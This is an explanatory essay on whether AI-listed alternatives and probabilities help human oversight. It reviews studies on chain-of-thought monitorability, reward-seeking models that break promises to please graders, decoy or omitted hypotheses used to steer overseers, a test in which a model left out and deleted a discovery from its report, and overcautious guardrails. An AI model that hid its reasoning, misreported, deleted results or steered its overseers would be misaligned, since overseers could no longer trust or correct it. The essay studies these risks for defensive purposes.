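|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
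| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Overall accuracy is 0.6 times the rate at which people agreed with right answers plus 0.4 times the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. Compared with people shown the answer alone, those shown probabilities corrected wrong answers 7.5 points more often but agreed with right ones 7.5 points less often. Overall accuracy therefore changed by 0.4 × 7.5 − 0.6 × 7.5 = −1.5 points. If the AI had been right on four questions in ten, the same changes would have raised accuracy by 1.5 points. These differences are small for groups of this size, but the calculation shows why more doubt can help or hurt depending on how often the model is right.

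On the logic questions, the AI's written explanations worked far better than anything else tried, whereas on the visual puzzles they had not significantly improved accuracy. Readers can check the steps in an explanation of a logic question against the text, but a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check. Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

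People didn't use all the information in the AI's probabilities on the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability was far enough above the runner-up's, and otherwise kept the person's answer. They devised this rule after the experiment, so it needs testing on new people, but it suggests that the second-best answer can be useful even when people don't read its probability carefully.

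The choice of questions may have made the probabilities less useful. Suppose an AI is normally right on 76% of puzzles and its probabilities are well calibrated. If researchers select a set on which it is right on 60%, its probabilities will be too high for that set.

### Advice from several models

A person can also get rival answers by asking several AI systems. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan. In the main experiment, 260 of them each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They answered on their own, read each AI's prediction and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

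The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of questions, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while people's first answers were right 64% of the time.

With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

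Whether the advisers agreed had a much larger effect on what people did. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority answer of three advisers.

| Task | Switched to the majority: all three agreed | Switched: two against one | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Kept it: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
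| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong about income, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it about four times in five. When one adviser disagreed with the other two, most of them kept it. Disagreement also made people less likely to correct a wrong answer. People who started with a wrong answer about income corrected it 90% of the time when all three advisers were right, but only 46% of the time when one of the three disagreed.

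Much of this is reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. A unanimous answer is therefore right 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027) = 93% of the time. The participants' advisers were not independent, since they came from one collection of trees trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence. Some participants also said they felt social pressure, such as having to go along with a majority.

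Split panels are harder to judge, and people gave narrow majorities less weight than a lone adviser who was just as likely to be right. When advisers are independent, one vote on each side cancels out, so a majority of two against one or three against two is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. In the income task, people switched to a lone adviser's answer 54% of the time, to a majority of two against one 44% of the time, and to a majority of three against two 30% of the time. The order was the same in the other two tasks.

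People may have been right to discount a narrow majority, because advisers are more likely to disagree on hard cases. But after a three-to-two split, they were no more accurate than before they saw the advice, and they were significantly less confident on the income and reoffending tasks. A four-to-one split improved accuracy on all three tasks. On the reoffending task, one dissenter among five also reduced switching from 67% to 38%.

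In another experiment, 88 people saw three advisers with photographs, names and a conversational style. These features made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the majority.

Tsuchiya and Baba suggest showing the advisers' reasons side by side, or having the AIs debate and then showing the person a summary of the arguments. They also caution that filtering out too much disagreement could make people rely too much on the AIs. Their experiment didn't test these ideas. It also used questions with only two possible answers, so whenever the advisers disagreed, the participant saw both answers. On an open question, such as a diagnosis, a minority adviser could suggest an answer the person had never considered.

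### Expertise and time

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, warns that heavy use of crowd workers limits what studies show about the people who would use a system. This applies to the experiments on lists above, which recruited members of the public online. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez call their participants experts, but the task, which involved telling apart things such as bears and bicycles, required no professional knowledge. Their study cost £7,150, and they say similar studies with doctors would be expensive.

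Specialists might use a list differently from crowd workers. An experienced lung doctor is better able to notice that the right diagnosis is missing, which would make "Other" more valuable, but may also need the list less, having already thought of most of its entries. The physicians in Pakistan had training in AI, and wrong suggestions still misled them. Their trial didn't compare a single suggestion with a list, so it can't show whether alternatives would have protected them.

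Reading alternatives also takes time. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, conformal sets made people significantly faster only on the names task. People were slower on cases where the model produced longer sets, even when they didn't see the sets, so a long list tends to appear when a decision is already slow. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had about one minute, and those with five advisers had to read five explanations in that time.

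A doctor can use extra time to gather evidence. Hullman and colleagues suggest that showing uncertainty could prompt doctors to do this, and that a doctor may be right to investigate a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely. The experiments on lists couldn't measure this benefit because they scored people on choosing the right label or move and gave them no way to order a test.

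## The argument that open alternatives make oversight easier

A doctor who checks a model's list of diagnoses is overseeing the model. Oversight means people, or tools working for them, checking and correcting what a model concludes or does. The argument for open alternatives is that an overseer who sees tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis, each with a probability, can catch a mistake that would pass unnoticed if the model wrote only "tuberculosis". It rests on five premises:

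1. The model still has live alternatives when it writes its report.
2. It gives them honest probabilities.
3. Comparing the listed rivals takes the overseer less work than solving the problem again.
4. The list doesn't mislead the overseer.
5. The benefit survives if the model favours one outcome.

Ordinary errors can break the first four. The fifth concerns a model whose training has given it a reason to steer the overseer.

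### Alternatives that the overseer can't see

Models often settle on an answer early in their reasoning, so the alternatives they list at the end may have stopped affecting the answer long before. The chain of thought can help an overseer notice this. If the model compares pneumonia with tuberculosis there and gives a reason for preferring one, the overseer can check the reason. But if pneumonia first appears in the final list, the model may have added it only to complete the list.

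This check needs written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors detect misbehaviour better when they can read a model's chain of thought than when they see only its actions. But models are getting better at working without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines two abilities that make a chain of thought less useful to an overseer. One is solving problems without written reasoning, which improved with better text prediction in the underlying model and with certain changes to its architecture. The other is controlling what the written reasoning shows, which can improve with reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. Wang and colleagues call these imperfect measures, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their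 reasoning.

In March 2026 OpenAI had published the more reassuring finding that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that further training after the first stage made them worse at it. The November study makes that finding harder to rely on. The evidence on unwritten reasoning is more consistent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers results in which models that predict text better also do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

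A model could weigh three diagnoses without writing down its reasoning and still report all three well, but the overseer would lose one way to tell whether the model was actually considering an alternative or had added it late. Another way is to give the model a new finding that favours pneumonia and see whether pneumonia's probability rises. This works whether or not the model writes down its reasoning.

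Training may also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, for example after training to shorten them. If the output were a set of hypotheses, the same reward might favour reasoning that accounts for each one, but Bakker and Anwar didn't test this.

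### Honest probabilities when nobody learns the answer

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only on questions whose answers eventually become known. A hospital can score a model's probability of tuberculosis once the laboratory result arrives. If the patient recovers without a firm diagnosis, the hospital can't score the probability, so the model isn't penalized for a dishonest one. Developers can train on cases with a known answer and hope that the model stays honest on the rest, but calibration has often transferred badly even between sets of questions with known answers.

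They could also have a grader judge the unresolved cases. The scoring rule then rewards the model for predicting the grader's verdict. Suppose 40% of such patients have tuberculosis, but the grader accepts the diagnosis 70% of the time because it fits the textbook description. The model scores best by giving tuberculosis a probability of 0.70.

A model might learn this as a general strategy. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task where it had to either keep a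 promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said that it rewarded honesty. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time. The leadership's stated preference was always the opposite of the grader's, so the late version mostly followed the grader's preference over its developer's. A separate experiment compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the copy.

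The o3 results come from unfinished versions of a model and concern promises and coding style, not probabilities. They still weaken the second premise, because a model that aims for the grader's approval and one that aims for the truth behave identically whenever the grader is right. Højmark and colleagues warn that when the grader is flawed, a model that aims for approval will pursue what looks correct. Their method could test this on hypothesis sets. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that graders like confident lists and another to believe that graders like cautious ones, then give both the same patient's case. If the two copies reported different probabilities, those probabilities would partly reflect what the model expected the grader to like.

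### When a list saves work

Suppose that checking one diagnosis takes an hour and diagnosing the patient from scratch takes ten. The overseer checks the listed diagnoses in order, stops when one proves right, and starts from scratch if none does. The table gives the expected hours for two lists, assuming every check is decisive.

| True probabilities of the three entries | From scratch | Checking only the first entry | Checking the whole list |
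|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.19, 0.05, 0.03 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

With the first list, the overseer always makes the first check, makes the second 50% of the time and the third 30% of the time, and starts from scratch 20% of the time. On average this takes 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 2 = 3.8 hours. The second list is like the ones Puri and colleagues' model wrote for questions with missing evidence, and reading past its first entry wastes time.

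Once the earlier entries have failed, the next one is worth checking if its chance of being right is greater than the time a check takes divided by the time starting over takes, a ratio of 10% here. The second entry then has a 0.20/0.50 = 40% chance in the first list and a 0.05/0.81 = 6% chance, approximately, in the second. The overseer has to work this out from the stated probabilities. If the model scales up the second list's probabilities to 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11, the second entry appears to have a 63% chance and looks well worth an hour. The third premise therefore depends partly on the second.

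The argument also depends on having an easy and decisive check. A laboratory test can often separate two diseases, but choosing among three proposed values for an integral may require computing the integral. Scientific ideas are harder still to check. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued probability over novelty. Automated evaluators, including language models acting as judges, agreed only weakly with them. An overseer choosing among rival explanations may thus pick the familiar one, and a second model may not be a good substitute.

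### Decoys and omissions

A list of hypotheses can mislead even if every entry is possible. Suppose the best estimates for a patient are pneumonia 0.40, tuberculosis 0.35, bronchitis 0.15, a fungal infection 0.03, an inhaled object 0.02 and anything else 0.05. A model that favours tuberculosis lists only tuberculosis, the fungal infection and the inhaled object. If the format makes the three probabilities sum to one, they become 0.875, 0.075 and 0.05. The odds between any two entries are correct, but the doctor sees that tuberculosis is more than eleven times as likely as the next entry and isn't told that pneumonia is more likely than tuberculosis.

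Adding a "none of the above" option would expose part of the problem. An honest report would then give the same three entries 0.35, 0.03 and 0.02, and put 0.60 on "none of the above". The doctor would know to keep looking, but not that a single missing disease is more likely than tuberculosis.

Scoring only the listed probabilities would reward the decoys. If the model reports its probabilities honestly, the expected average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the list with decoys and 0.20 for a list of pneumonia, tuberculosis and bronchitis. The list with decoys scores better because decoys are nearly always wrong, which makes it easy to give them accurate probabilities. The reward used by Puri and colleagues corrects this by adding a point for each right answer. The expected reward is then 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.31 for the list with decoys and 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 for the better list.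 A developer can penalize omissions this way on cases with known answers.

An overseer can compare the model's list of hypotheses with answers sampled separately from the same model. If the model names pneumonia in 40% of independent replies, the chance that it never appears in ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. A diagnosis that appears repeatedly in the samples but not in the list is worth investigating, though it doesn't prove dishonesty, since written and sampled sets often differ for innocent reasons. The check can't detect the omission if the model also leaves pneumonia out of every sample. Samples from another model may help, although different models share many errors.

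Models omit some hypotheses so predictably that an overseer can add them to the request. Evans reports that no model spontaneously proposed null hypotheses, such as that a treatment has no effect, while people proposed them more freely. An overseer could therefore include a null hypothesis in every request for rival explanations.

GPT-5.6 has also left out important findings in a test. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, told models that they were research agents that had made and verified a discovery. Each model had to write a progress report covering that discovery and two or three minor findings. The prompt mentioned that such reports often leak to the military. When the discovery could be misused, GPT-5.6 left it out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the runs, it also deleted the result. In one run, it deleted the only copy of a proof that would have broken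 much of today's encryption and reported only the ordinary findings.

Preventing misuse may be a good motive, but the person reading the report was still misled. Models differed a great deal. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the discovery, and always reported it when they did. The test used an artificial scenario and no lists of hypotheses, so it shows only that a model can write a normal-looking report that omits the most important item.

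### A model that favours one outcome

A model that favours one answer has more ways to steer the overseer when it reports a list. If it favours tuberculosis, for example, it can also choose which alternatives the overseer compares with tuberculosis. But a list contains more claims for the overseer to test, and a model that distorts many lists must keep them consistent with one another and with the evidence. None of the studies described here measures which effect is larger.

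Random audits are likely to catch a model that has to distort many reports to influence an outcome. If an overseer rechecks a random 5% of reports and 50 are distorted, the chance of missing all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the model needs to distort only one report, the chance of missing it is 95%.

Audits also rely on the model being unable to tell that it is being checked, because an honest-looking answer is weak evidence of honesty if the model knows it is being audited. Højmark and colleagues found cases in which models recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

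### Judging an action by the most cautious plausible theory

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have made the strongest case for keeping alternatives open, and their approach avoids some of these problems by having a program compare the hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a system called Scientist AI, which generates theories to explain its observations, keeps all the plausible ones, and answers questions by averaging over them. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to keep every plausible theory. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, the network can assign all its probability to the other without getting a worse training score.

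The theories can include different readings of an instruction. A guardrail, meaning a program that checks proposed actions, could then reject an action even if it is dangerous under only some of the plausible readings.

Averaging across theories can still hide one that predicts disaster. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the theories to a committee of equally credible people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The member who is right may lose a vote, but the committee can't underestimate the true risk if it adopts its highest estimate of harm.

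Some theories are more credible than others, so the proposal ranks them by posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the running total, which is its own posterior plus those of all the theories ranked above it. It then judges the action by the remaining theory that predicts the most harm. Here is an invented example with four theories about a drug's effect.

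| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Probability that the drug does serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.11. With *α* at 0.2, only theories A and B remain, and the estimate is 0.02. Lowering *α* to 0.1 keeps C as well and raises the estimate to 0.50. Lowering it to 0.04 keeps all four theories and raises the estimate to 0.90. If the hospital rejects drugs with more than a 20% chance of serious harm, whether it rejects this one depends on the choice of *α*.

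Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds at every step:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept,

provided that *α* is less than *δ* times the prior probability of the true theory, meaning its probability before any data. If that prior is 0.01 and the designer accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, *α* must be below 0.0005. With the same 5% tolerance, an *α* of 0.1 could never qualify, because the true theory would need a prior above 2.

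The proof allows the system's own actions to affect the data it sees. But it assumes the true theory is among the candidates, so the bound gives no guarantee if that theory was left out. It also assumes exact posteriors, which a real system would have to approximate. The designer must choose *α* without knowing which theory is true, and therefore without knowing the true theory's prior. Every theory must also give a probability of harm, so someone has to specify what counts as harm or supply data from which the system can learn it.

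Keeping several theories can also help prevent tampering. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the monitoring system *records* harm. As long as the monitoring system works, no observation can distinguish the two theories. A system that has settled on the second would not treat disabling the monitoring system as harmful. If *α* is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the monitoring system first fails, so it could reject an action that would disable monitoring. The two theories differ in much the same way as the aims of pleasing a grader and being right.

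### The cost of caution

One objection is that some theory will predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns. Each action earned a partly random reward, but a reward above a set threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories about which features of an action raised its reward. For a 5% chance of failure, the proof would require *α* below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

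With *α* near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With *α* near 1, it rejected very few actions and explosions were frequent; it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of exploding. At middle values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. So the settings that were useful in the game were far from those the proof covers.

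Overcaution is first on their list of open problems. They point out that even a very large dataset may not rule out every simple theory that wrongly labels harmless actions as harmful. They suggest, as one remedy, having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, which would count as evidence against such theories.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes a system that compares Scientist AI's predictions with safety thresholds and lets an action proceed, asks for further verification or human approval, or withholds the action and falls back on something safer. Having options besides rejection makes excessive caution less disruptive for the user, but it gives reviewers more work, and a guardrail that sends them nearly every action makes oversight harder.

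### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the fifth premise. They propose training the predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding a prediction for what it causes after release. The data also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating their aims. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from releasing it are too far above those from staying silent.

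They define a dangerous predictor as one that would still carry more than an acceptable risk of harm behind this guardrail. Their bound is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Predictors drawn at random before training can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

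The argument that *R* is small resembles the one about audits. To cause a complicated harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger on many related questions in a coordinated way, and very few random predictors would do that. *C* should be small because nothing in the training favours predictors for their effects on the world. The paper doesn't measure either number in a trained system. The bound is also meant for harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it wouldn't help when one modest distortion is enough.

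The guarantee is relative to the best conclusions the data support. If the data are too sparse to reveal a hazard, an honest predictor will miss it. Bengio and colleagues leave such honest mistakes out of scope, along with deliberate misuse. They also acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. Its stated probabilities might then not reflect what it believes, so the second premise would be only partly met.

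Their rule suggests a test for language model training methods. Rewarding a model when its set of hypotheses matches a fixed answer key seems compatible with the rule. The rule would forbid rewarding the model based on what a reviewer does after reading the set, because the model could then learn to steer the reviewer.

### Keeping a decision open to challenge

Another argument for open alternatives is that they make oversight easier, even if they don't make answers more accurate. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses terms with several legitimate meanings. A manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant might care about productivity, leadership or teamwork. If the model silently picks one meaning and names a candidate, the manager may mistake the result for an objective finding, and a rejected applicant can't see which choice to dispute.

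People and institutions usually settle ambiguous terms through procedures that others can follow. A court gives reasons under its own name, and the losing side can often appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model's answer typically lacks these safeguards and moves the power to settle a meaning from accountable people to the companies that design and deploy models.

After a new law prohibited school library books depicting "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its collection for them. The Bible is a borderline case, because some passages refer to such acts. A yes-or-no answer hides this, whereas a short explanation of why the book might or might not qualify would give the school board something to discuss.

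Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite work in which several models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. When the models had to judge what would benefit humanity, they disagreed in 85% of the scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this disagreement reflects a real choice between defensible values. An engineer might treat it as noise and rewrite the principle until the models agree, but the researchers think full agreement could be more worrying because it would hide the choice.

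This gives an overseer a reason to want alternatives even when the model's own choice is acceptable. A useful list would pair each meaning with the applicant it favours, so that the manager could see whether the choice of meaning matters. Probabilities are the wrong way to present the alternatives, because "There is a 0.6 chance that qualified means productive" would at best predict what the manager had in mind, and it can't settle what the employer ought to value.

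The argument is conceptual, and its authors concede that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. A model that writes the list also decides which meanings to include, so it could make the one it would have chosen anyway look like the only reasonable choice by listing it with two implausible ones. A list also doesn't create a right of appeal. A rejected applicant could use it only if the employer disclosed it and had a procedure for reopening the decision.
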